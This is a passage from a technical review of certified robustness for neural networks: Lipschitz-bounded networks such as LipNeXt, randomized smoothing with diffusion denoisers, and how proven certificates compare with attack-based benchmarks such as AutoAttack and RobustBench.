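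Transformers, the design behind current language models, appeared mainly in small versions. Their attention layers multiply computed values, so a verifier needs bounds for products as well as for ReLUs. The two vision transformers in the table have two and three layers and use batch normalisation instead of the standard layer normalisation. They classify CIFAR-10 photographs with about 60% accuracy, and the tasks allow each pixel value to change by no more than 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, far more than α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues caution that false proofs may go undetected on this benchmark because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the regular track.

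The sentence classification benchmark includes tasks such as detecting whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The proofs cover only this network. Each perturbation set is a box around the lists for several rewordings of a sentence, so a rewording whose list falls outside the box has no guarantee.

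## Certificates from a model's construction: Lipschitz bounds and random noise

Bound propagation takes a trained network and requires a new proof at each input. Two other methods construct the model so that one theorem gives a certificate at any input. The first builds a network whose scores can change only slowly as the input changes. The second replaces a model's single decision with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Both usually work with ℓ₂ distance, and both have been used to certify decisions on full-size photographs.

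### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Suppose the margin m has the constant K in ℓ₂ distance. Moving the input by a distance r then changes the margin by at most K·r, so for every x′ at distance r from x,

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − K·r

The right-hand side is positive whenever r < m(x)/K. Every input closer to x than m(x)/K therefore receives the same decision as x, so m(x)/K is a certified radius. Replacing K with an upper bound also gives a valid radius, though a smaller one.

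Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's successive steps gives an upper bound on K. The constant of a weighted-sum layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so its constant is 1.

In the toy network, the first layer computes s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. Since s² + t² = 2(x₁² + x₂²), it stretches every vector by exactly √2. The margin is 1 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(t). Subtracting one number from another magnifies a change in the pair by at most √2, which happens when one number rises and the other falls by the same amount. ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so the Lipschitz bound is √2 × 1 × √2 = 2. At (1, 0) the margin is 1, so the certified radius is 1/2. This equals the robust radius, because the margin near (1, 0) is 1 + 2x₂, which falls at a rate of 2 as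 x₂ decreases.

Most papers write the formula with an extra √2:

certified radius = margin / (√2 · L)

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of class scores, while K is the constant of the margin. The toy network's scores are 1 + ReLU(s) and ReLU(t), so L = √2 and the radius is 1/(√2 × √2) = 1/2, as before. The √2 in the formula accounts for subtracting one score from the other to get the margin. K already includes this factor, so dividing by √2 · K would count the subtraction twice and give a radius of only 0.35. With more than two classes, the formula uses the highest-scoring rival. Every other rival has a lower score, and the same bound limits how fast it can close the gap, so the radius holds for those classes too.

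Once the Lipschitz constant is known, certifying an input takes one run of the network to compute the margin, the only other number in the formula.

### Why the product of layer norms is usually too large

Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer doubles one coordinate and so has norm 2, which makes the product of their norms 4. With ten such pairs the product is 4¹⁰, or more than a million, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor. The product would be accurate only if each layer sent the vector it stretches most into the direction that the next layer stretches most, which rarely happens in a trained network.

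ReLUs and cancellation add to the error. In the earlier example with the constant margin 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), no change to x can alter the decision, but the product of the layer norms is still 2, which gives a certified radius of only 0.125.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep the Lipschitz constant small, so calculating it more accurately would not be enough. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin of an ordinary image classifier around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin was 10.2 at the photograph and reached zero within a distance of about 0.07. For a network whose constant they had limited to 1, the margin fell slowly, and the certified radius for the same photograph was about 0.24.

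### Layers that preserve distance

An orthogonal matrix can change a vector's direction but not its length. In two dimensions, the orthogonal matrices are the rotations and reflections. The toy network's first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so dividing its weights by √2 would make it orthogonal. If every weight matrix in a network is orthogonal, the product of their norms is 1 however many layers there are. The product is also a much more accurate bound, because a layer that stretches all directions equally has no most-stretched direction for the next layer to shrink.

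ReLUs fit poorly into this design because they turn all negative numbers into 0. This erases the differences between those numbers, so the margin changes more slowly than the bound allows. Designers of these networks often instead use functions with a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, such as the absolute value, or a step that sorts pairs of numbers.

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to each weight matrix, and the corrected matrix is no longer orthogonal. Some methods add a penalty that pulls the weights back, but they stay only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is not exactly 1. Others train a free matrix θ and use the weights exp(θ − θᵀ), where θᵀ is the transpose of θ (its rows and columns swapped) and exp is the matrix exponential. These weights are orthogonal for every θ, because A = θ − θᵀ satisfies Aᵀ = −A, so the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), the inverse of exp(A).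 A newer approach changes the training step so that it moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

A Lipschitz certificate is valid only if the constant is not underestimated. A common way to estimate a spectral norm, the power method, approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimated constant is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the code for one certifier, GloRo, that found flaws an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than that result allows.

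### Training for large margins

Limiting the Lipschitz constant L makes certificates easy to compute but doesn't make them large. When L = 1, certifying a radius ε requires a margin above √2·ε, which is 0.2 for ε = 36/255 and 1.41 for ε = 1. Ordinary training can lower its loss by scaling up all the scores, but a network with a fixed constant can't, so it has to move its decision boundary away from the training examples.

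Training therefore builds the required margin into the loss, typically by subtracting √2·ε from the score of the correct class. For two classes, the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−(m − √2·ε))), where m is the margin. An input whose margin is exactly √2·ε then has a loss of 0.69, the same as an input on the decision boundary has in ordinary training. Later versions set the subtracted amount separately for each rival class, so that training concentrates on close rivals.

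More training data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Many recent networks train partly on images from a generative model.

### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Attention layers, which transformers depend on, replace each element of a sequence with a weighted average of all the elements. The weights come from products between elements, so the input affects both the values and how the layer mixes them. Take the simplest case, with two elements x and t that are single numbers and every learned weight equal to 1. The new value of x is

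w·x + (1 − w)·t, where w = e^(x·x) / (e^(x·x) + e^(x·t))

At x = 0 the two weights are equal, and the output is t/2. The slope of the output with respect to x there is 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. Since t can be any number, no finite constant bounds the slope for all inputs.

A Lipschitz constant exists if the inputs must stay in a limited range, but in this example it grows with the square of the range. One replacement scores pairs of elements by their negative squared distance, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels with fixed weights.

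### LipNeXt

The strongest results for this approach come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, ICLR 2026), a network design with a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipNeXt networks have up to 2 billion weights, whereas earlier networks of this kind mostly had at most 32 million and soon stopped improving when made larger.

Two changes made this possible. The first speeds up the training step, which multiplies each orthogonal matrix by the exponential of a small correction A. Calculating this exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so I + A + A²/2 is close enough, where I is the identity matrix. The errors accumulate, so the program resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

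The second change removes convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. The theorem assumes that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the other. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices for the mixing. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because nothing combined information from different parts of the image.

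The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent, together with those of BRONet, one of the best earlier networks.

| Network | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
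| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, quadrupling the network's size raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii below.

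| Network | Weights | Ordinary, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Ordinary, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

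At radius 1 the gain over the earlier network is large. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by only half a percentage point and has more than 20 times as many weights, although BRONet also had extra training data. In tests on 400 of the classes, width helped more than depth. Widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers raised it from 26.2% to 26.8%.

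Even the largest network loses much of its accuracy at the larger radius, which is still small in visual terms. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ₂ distance of 1 can change a single colour value from one extreme to the other, or 1,000 values by 8 each. LipNeXt is also trained with reduced-precision numbers, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, the claim that its Lipschitz constant is 1 depends on rounding throughout training as well as in the final calculation.

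### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get certificates from almost any classifier without examining its layers. Others had already proposed the same construction and proved weaker guarantees for it, but Cohen and colleagues found the exact certified radius.

The method starts from an ordinary classifier f, called the base model. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to choose after someone adds random noise to the input. The noise is Gaussian: each pixel value changes by an independent random amount that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For a neural network nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so the certification program estimates them:

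1. It runs the base model on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and picks the class A that gets the most votes.
2. It runs the base model on n new noisy copies, often 100,000, and counts the votes k for A.
3. From k and n, it calculates a lower bound p on the true probability of A. The chance that p is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above ½, it returns class A and the certified radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

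Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) ≈ 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2. Step 2 needs new copies because A won the vote in step 1 partly by luck, so counting those votes again would overstate A's probability.

The noise is much larger than the changes the certificate covers. For a photograph with about 150,000 values and σ = 0.5, the noise typically has an ℓ₂ length of 0.5 × √150,000, or about 194, while certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random change "drowns out" the small deliberate one.

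### Why the radius holds

If an attacker moves the input x by a vector δ of length r, the noisy copies spread around x + δ instead of x. The program has established only that class A has a probability of at least p around x, so the proof has to cover the base model that fits this fact and gives A the lowest probability around x + δ.

For any point z, compare how likely the noise around x + δ is to produce z with how likely the noise around x is. The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises steadily in that direction. The worst model therefore gives class A to the points that lie furthest back, where the ratio is lowest, until their probability around x adds up to p. It gives every other point to a different class. Its decision boundary is flat, perpendicular to δ, and at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the input by r brings it closer to that boundary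 by r, so the probability of A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This is above ½ exactly when r < σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Within that radius, A keeps its majority under the worst model, and therefore under every model that fits the facts, including the real one. The same argument shows that the radius is the largest possible without further information about the base model, because for any larger distance there is a base model with the same vote around x whose smoothed decision changes.

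Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. If p(x) is the probability of a class around x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base model. The difference between two such quantities has a constant of at most 2/σ. Dividing the margin between the two leading classes by this constant gives

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

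Instead of estimating the runner-up's probability p_B, the program assumes the worst case, that it equals 1 − p_A. The formula then reduces to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). This assumption can be far too pessimistic when there are many classes. If A has a probability of 0.4 and no other class exceeds 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of about half of σ, but the program abstains because 0.4 is below ½.

### A worked certificate

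Suppose σ = 0.5, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and 99,000 of the noisy copies vote for A, an observed share of 0.99. The lower bound is the value of p at which 99,000 or more votes would occur with probability 0.001. This value is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. A less lopsided vote gives a much smaller radius, 0.63 with 90,000 votes for A and 0.12 with 60,000.

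If all 100,000 copies vote for A, the true probability may still be slightly below 1. The bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.001, which is 0.99993, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. No input can get a larger certificate with these settings, even if the base model returns A for every possible image. Taking more samples raises this maximum slowly, from 1.6 with 10,000 samples to 1.9 with 100,000 and 2.2 with a million.

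In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples, for which the ceiling on the certified radius is 0.8. Its certified accuracy was 35.3% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.

### What 99.9% confidence means

The 0.1% chance of error comes from the random noise that the certification program draws. If the program ran on the same input many times, with new noise each time, at most one run in a thousand would return a false certificate. When the lower bound is correct, which it is in at least 99.9% of runs, every input within the radius keeps its class under g. The 0.1% is therefore not the share of inputs within the radius that might change class.

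The failure probability α applies to each certificate separately, so certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001 can be expected to produce up to about ten false certificates. The real number is probably lower, because a bound that is slightly too high produces a false certificate only if the base model is also close to the worst case.

Hu and colleagues argue that even this uncertainty makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it would take many more samples. The second point looks weak. In the worked example, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million with the same 100,000 samples reduces the radius only from 1.145 to about 1.135, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depended on α. Still, no number of samples can eliminate the chance of a wrong certificate, whereas the other methods do not depend on chance.

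### Which classifier the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g and guarantees nothing about a single run of the base model f. If f misclassified only x itself, the vote would not change, because random noise almost never lands on one exact point.

The toy network's decision changes from A to B at (1, −0.5), a distance of 0.5 from (1, 0). With σ = 0.5, class A's exact share of the votes at (1, 0) is 1 − Φ(−1) + Φ(−1)²/2 = 0.854, which gives a certified radius of 0.527. If the network returned B for every input with x₂ below −0.5, its boundary would be a straight line, A's share would be Φ(1) = 0.841, and the radius would be exactly 0.5. The actual radius is larger because the boundary bends away for x₁ below 0.5, which leaves class B a smaller region. The point (1, −0.51) lies within the certified radius, so the smoothed classifier provably returns A there,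 while the base network returns B.

The certificate applies only if the system also makes its decisions by vote. Predicting this way takes less computation than certifying, because finding the majority takes fewer samples than bounding its size precisely. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, a prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, and a certificate from 100,000 took 110 seconds. The program abstains when the vote is too close to call, which happened on 12% of test images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

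An attacker can exploit this by changing the input, within the certified radius, so that the vote for A falls to just over half. The smoothed classifier still chooses A, but a program with a limited number of samples will often abstain, so the certificate rules out a wrong class without guaranteeing an answer.

### Choosing the noise level

The theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is useful only if the base model recognises noisy images. Training only on clean images does not prepare a model for this, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images too. Their ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3, with a different σ for each radius.

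More noise allows larger radii but removes detail needed to classify images. Sun and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with a single base classifier. At σ = 0.25, its smoothed version classified 86.6% of the test images correctly but could not certify any at radius 1. At σ = 1, it classified only 48.0% correctly but certified 19.3% at radius 1 and a few at radius 2.5.

They then let the noise level σ vary from one image to another. Choosing the σ that gives each image the largest radius would break the proof, since a small change to the image could change σ and with it the classifier. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified region, and they checked the proof by computer in Lean. To keep σ constant, they also smooth the program that chooses it. Each image gets one radius within which the choice of σ cannot change and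 another within which the class cannot change, and the smaller of the two is the certificate. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

On ImageNet, choosing the noise level for each image gave a certified accuracy of 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. Both fall between the results for two fixed noise levels. A fixed σ of 0.5 gave 52.4% at radius 1 and 0% at radius 2, and a fixed σ of 1 gave 37.4% and 24.0%.

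### Diffusion denoisers and the best recent results

The largest improvement since 2019 came from removing the noise before classifying. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues did this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, which learns to estimate the noise in a picture. For each noisy copy, they subtracted the estimated noise in one step and gave the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because it places no conditions on f, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as the base model. Both can be existing models, used without further training.

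The diffusion model's errors in estimating the noise remain in the cleaned image, and they grow with σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to cope with these errors. They used an attack-like search to find noise whose removal most misleads the classifier, and added the results to its training data.

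Cleaning the image in several steps instead of one can recover more detail, but it takes longer and adds randomness. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 paper on such multi-step methods, this randomness consistently lowered accuracy on clean images. Taking a vote over several cleaned versions of each noisy copy raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy further.

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to give an image and its noisy versions nearly the same internal representation, then trained it to classify images. The network needs no separate denoiser and classifies a noisy copy in a single forward pass.

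The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

| Source | Base model | Noisy copies per image | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Network trained on noisy images | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Sun and colleagues, σ fixed at 0.5 | Diffusion denoiser and a classifier with 305 million weights | 10,000 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 0.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | Single network for noisy images | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
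| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Diffusion denoiser and a retrained classifier with 87 million weights | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues' figures are the highest, but they come from only 100 test images. Chance could move a result of 64% on 100 images by about nine points in either direction. Lei and colleagues used 500 images, which reduces this to about four points. The classifier also affects the results. When Lei and colleagues tested the one-step diffusion method with a classifier the size of their own network, it reached 41.4% at radius 1, compared with the 52.4% that Sun and colleagues obtained with a larger classifier.

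These test sets are small because certificates are slow to compute. Lei and colleagues measured the time per ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Their smaller network needed 6 seconds for 10,000 noisy copies, and the larger one in the table needed 1 minute 41 seconds for 100,000. The one-step diffusion method took almost 4 minutes for 10,000 copies, and the slowest multi-step method took 52 minutes. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, a 2026 paper, describes a classifier that uses an existing pretrained model's representations. On ImageNet it was 9 to 12 times faster than the leading diffusion methods, with competitive certified accuracy.

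Other work tries to avoid most of the sampling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the base model once and use its slope at the input to predict how its scores would vary under noise. They then sample from the predicted distribution, which takes very little time. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the slope describes the model accurately only for small changes, and the noise is not small. The confidence bound accounts for chance in the sampling, but not for any difference between the predicted distribution and the votes the base model would cast.

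### The three methods compared

Differences in the choice of distance limit comparisons between the methods. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values by 8/255 moves it an ℓ₂ distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. An ℓ₂ certificate would need a radius of about 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a standard target for bound propagation. At an ℓ₂ radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' classifier with variable noise had a certified accuracy of about 9%.

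| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain, for the network itself | Certain, for the network itself | Holds except for a chosen chance of error, such as 0.1%, and only for the smoothed classifier |
| Usual distance | ℓ∞ | ℓ₂ | ℓ₂ |
| Cost of one certificate | About two runs of the network for interval bounds; up to many minutes with branch and bound | One run | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 runs |
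| Models supported | Networks whose every operation has known bounds; large ones are usually out of reach unless few inputs can change | Only networks built from layers with limited constants, which excludes standard attention | Any classifier, but the radii are useful only if it recognises noisy inputs |
| Main source of error | Loose bounds on undecided ReLUs | Margins that are small compared with the constant | Base model's mistakes on noisy inputs, and the ceiling set by the number of samples |

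## What a certificate establishes and what an attack test establishes

Bound propagation, Lipschitz constants and randomized smoothing all give a distance within which a decision cannot change. An attack test instead searches the perturbation set for an input that gets a different decision. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the result by running the model on that input. A search that finds none may have missed one.

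### Bounds from above and below

Tests and proofs limit the robust radius from opposite sides.

| Result at one input | What it proves about the robust radius |
|---|---|
| An attack finds a different decision at distance d | It is at most d |
| An attack finds no different decision | Nothing |
| A verifier proves local robustness at distance r | It is at least r |
| An incomplete verifier fails to prove robustness | Nothing |
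| A complete verifier returns a counterexample at distance d | It is at most d |
| A complete verifier runs out of time | Nothing |

For the toy network at (1, 0), interval bounds certify every radius below 0.25, and the earlier attack found a counterexample at (1, −0.6), a distance of 0.6, so the robust radius is between 0.25 and 0.6. Linear bounds raise the lower limit to 0.5. An attack that looks for the closest counterexample, instead of any within a fixed distance, lowers the upper limit to 0.5 as well. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call these minimum-norm attacks and note that the distance they return is never smaller than the true minimum.

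A failed attack is still evidence of robustness. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the attack finds counterexamples when they exist, which can't be determined from the failure alone.

Counterexamples are also much easier to check than proofs. When two tools disagree in the annual verification competition, the tool that reports a violation must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues describe how they tightened this check in 2026 by requiring the input to meet the stated conditions exactly. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that met the conditions only within a numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct.

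The organisers have no comparable check for proofs, so for now users have to trust the verifier. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can verify. In the regular track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. Among those eight, the number of such answers ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early version of a tool still under development.

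### Bracketing the accuracy on a test set

Over a whole test set, the same reasoning bounds robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and robustly at a given radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound and empirical robust accuracy an upper bound. A complete verifier with a time limit gives both bounds, because it proves or disproves robustness for every input on which it finishes.

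The six networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition show how narrow the bracket on robust accuracy can be. For the standard-width CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the 10,000 test images and ran out of time on 1.34%. The network's robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49%, if none of the unfinished images is robust, and 36.83%, if all of them are. Ladner and colleagues do not specify whether the unfinished runs include images that the network misclassifies, but any such images would lower the upper limit, so robust accuracy is within this range either way.

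| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Unfinished (%) | Range for robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
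| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

At 2/255, the narrower CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher. But the ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust by as much as 8.6 points. Its lower certified accuracy may only mean that proofs about it take longer. At 8/255, the wide network could be more robust by at most 0.4 points.

The bracket also shows how much of the lost accuracy is a proven weakness. The standard-width network at 8/255 classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, but at most 36.83% both correctly and robustly. So for at least 20.36% of the images, it classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some perturbed version within 8/255.

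### What random tests measure

Suppose a tester tries 10,000 random changes within a perturbation set and the decision never changes. If a share q of the set produced a different decision, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − q)^10,000. This chance drops to 5% at

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The tester can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.03% of the set causes failures. This bound is useful if the changes also occur at random in practice, but an attacker chooses the change and needs only one failing input.

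The two cases can differ greatly, as the weighted sum over 784 pixels from the first section shows. Suppose the decision changes when the sum falls by 3.92. An attacker who knows the weights can cause this by moving each pixel by only 0.005. If a tester instead moves each pixel by 0.01, up or down at random, the chance of lowering the sum by at least 3.92 is less than one in 10⁴². Even 100 million of these random tests would almost certainly all pass.

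Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, add random sampling to a verifier. They run the network on random inputs from the perturbation set and record each neuron's lowest and highest values. A classical statistical result then guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that at most a chosen fraction of the set produces values outside the recorded range. The result does not limit how far outside the range those values can fall, so they also estimate that distance using the statistics of extreme values. Linear bounds computed from these narrower ranges, instead of proven ones, gave radii up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case verifiers, with at least 99% confidence.

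The argument for the method is that a formal verifier rejects a whole region if a single point in it fails, even if that point would almost never occur. This objection is reasonable for sensor noise but weaker for deliberate attacks.

Randomized smoothing also draws random samples, but its theorem turns the result into a guarantee about every change within the radius.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

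Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial examples. Brau and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which a defence works against known attacks but later fails against stronger ones, or against the same attacks with better settings. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Single papers often broke many at once. According to *AutoAdvExBench*, Athalye and colleagues broke eight in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. Breaking one defence is now so routine that researchers typically no longer regard it as a contribution.

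An attack test run in good faith can miss a counterexample that exists. Suppose someone protects the toy network by rounding each input to the nearest tenth. Tiny changes to the input now have no effect on the margin, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A downhill search that starts at (1, 0) has no direction to follow, so it stops there and finds no counterexample. Yet the network still returns B at (1, −0.6). An attacker who knows about the rounding can follow the slope of the original network and apply the rounding only to check the result. Biggio and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident in 2013, when flat scores made neural networks seem hard to evade.

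An attack designed around a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for testing defences, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises. The checklist includes using adaptive attacks, using several kinds of attack, and verifying that each search has converged rather than stopped too early.

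### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, builds some of this advice into a fixed program. It runs four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

- A version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size tries to raise the ordinary training loss.
- The same search, with a loss based on differences between scores, tries to reach particular wrong classes.
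- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the closest point on the boundary with a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the scores, so a flat slope doesn't stop it.

Croce and Hein stress that their attack program, AutoAttack, is "parameter-free", according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Testers therefore can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings, deliberately or not. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, nearly all of them scored lower than in the original papers.

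RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It excludes defences that only make gradients useless to an attacker, and it invites outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks. Research groups had each chosen their own tests, and RobustBench gave them a common one with fixed radii, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The accuracy measured by an attack test depends on the attack used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 photographs under AutoAttack and under 100 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to 4/255. Accuracy was between 2.3 and 6 points lower under AutoAttack for every network listed. One network scored 48.4% under the simpler attack and 42.4% under AutoAttack. Another scored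 46.0% and 43.1%, so changing the attack reversed their ranking.

### Stronger attackers in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy measured with any attack, including AutoAttack, is an upper limit on a model's true accuracy under attack. Scionis and colleagues looked for combinations of attacks that would lower AutoAttack's figure. They started from a pool of minimum-norm attacks, chose the most productive combinations on 17 robust models, and tested them on 13 others. On average, their strongest combination was 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack under ℓ∞ distance and 1.5 points stronger under ℓ₂ distance. For one ImageNet model, it reduced the measured accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated that model's robustness by at least 4.8 points.

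The new figure is also only an upper limit. Scionis and colleagues measure each attack against the best result that any attack in their pool achieves, so a weakness that the whole pool misses would go undetected. A high score can reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and they point out that AutoAttack offers no way to tell which.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break published defences without human help. An agent receives a paper and its code and must produce adversarial images, which the benchmark scores by running the defence on them. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the real implementations broke 21% of them. In the later conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real implementations and 87% of the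 simplified ones. AI models have improved considerably since. However, a success in the benchmark does not prove that the published defence is broken, because some of the implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

A better attack can later lower a model's empirical robust accuracy, but not its certified accuracy, unless the verifier or its implementation was wrong.

### Why certified accuracy is so much lower

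*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 as the most robust network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It classifies 93.6% of ordinary test images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead puts a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with the same underlying design, in first place. The certified network in the table above reaches 35.49% at the same radius, almost 40 points below MeanSparse's accuracy under AutoAttack.

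| | RobustBench leader | Certified network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 93.6% | 57.19% |
| Proven lower limit on robust accuracy | Not recorded | 35.49% |
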